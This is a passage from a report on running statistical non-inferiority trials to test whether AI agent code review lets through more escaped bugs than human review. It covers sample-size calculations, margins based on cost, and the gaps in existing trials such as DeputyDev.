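
A **non-inferiority test** is designed to show that a new method is not unacceptably worse than the old one. The researchers first choose a margin, δ, the largest increase in escaped bugs they would accept. Agent review passes only if the upper confidence limit for the increase is below that margin. If p is the share of changes with an escaped bug under either method, the number of changes needed in each group is

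n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

With a one-sided 5% test, z₁ is 1.645, which limits the chance of passing an agent whose true rate is at the margin to 5%. With 80% power, z₂ is 0.842, which gives an agent that is truly equal an 80% chance of passing. If 5% of changes carry an escaped bug and the margin is one percentage point,

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 5,900

The table shows how to read some possible results.

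| Changes in each group | With escaped bugs, human review | With escaped bugs, agent review | Increase, in points | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,900 | 295 | 295 | 0 | 0.66 | passes |
| 5,900 | 295 | 310 | 0.25 | 0.92 | passes |
| 5,900 | 295 | 325 | 0.51 | 1.18 | inconclusive |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.58 | inconclusive |

In the last row, the two methods perform identically, but the trial is so small that the agent could really be letting through 3.6 more faulty changes per 100.

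If the baseline is 5%, a one-point margin allows a fifth more escaped bugs. The margin should depend on how much the team saves and how much an escaped bug costs. If skipping a colleague's review saves $40 per change and an escaped bug costs $4,000, the savings cover one extra escaped bug per 100 changes, so the margin should be one point. If an escaped bug costs $40,000, the margin should be a tenth of a point.

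Several realistic requirements make the trial larger:

- If the trial compares both agent review and combined review with human review, and uses a 2.5% test for each comparison, it needs about 7,500 changes per group.
- If it counts only serious bugs that affect 1% of changes, and again allows a fifth more, it needs about 30,600 per group.
- If it assigns whole teams, changes from the same team resemble each other and provide less information. With 100 changes per team and a correlation of 0.01 between them, the basic comparison needs about 11,700 changes from 117 teams in each group.

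The formula covers only whether a change has an escaped bug. Weighting bugs by severity would require a separate calculation, because a few outages could dominate the result.

Large companies could easily enrol enough changes. Meta's system has reviewed as many as 25,000 in a day. Smaller companies would have to pool their changes. A company that merges 500 a month would need almost three years to fill three groups of 5,900, and the models it uses would change several times before the trial ended.

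### What existing trials leave out

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned changes to human, agent and combined review and then counted escaped bugs. The nearest ones measured time. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes a 30-day experiment at the Indian healthcare company Tata 1mg in summer 2024, which assigned a third of pull requests to an AI reviewer using GPT-4o and the rest to two control groups. The second control group was useful because any difference between the two shows how much variation to expect without the AI. But the analysis dropped the largest quarter of pull requests, which are often the hardest to review. The randomised trials in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* also tested whether AI suggestions slowed reviewers down, and did not count escaped bugs.

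A convincing trial would also need controls that most existing studies lack:

- **Equal spending.** At the prices used earlier, half an hour of a colleague's time costs as much as 15 reviews by Opus 5. One group should give the agent the same budget as the colleague. Another could spend the money on a stronger writer, which was cheaper than adding a reviewer in the experiment with Claude and Codex.
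- **Reviewers who own the code.** The experiments that counted planted bugs used outsiders.
- **Private repositories.** Scores on public code may overstate what agents would find in a company's own.
- **Independent funding.** Most of CRBugBench's researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, while Meta and Anthropic reported on their own systems. A company can supply the code and the reviewers, but outside researchers should publish the analysis plan in advance and control the random assignment.
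- **Repetition as models change.** A newer model can miss bugs that its predecessor caught. A company could keep assigning a small share of changes at random after the trial, to find out whether a new model lets more bugs through.
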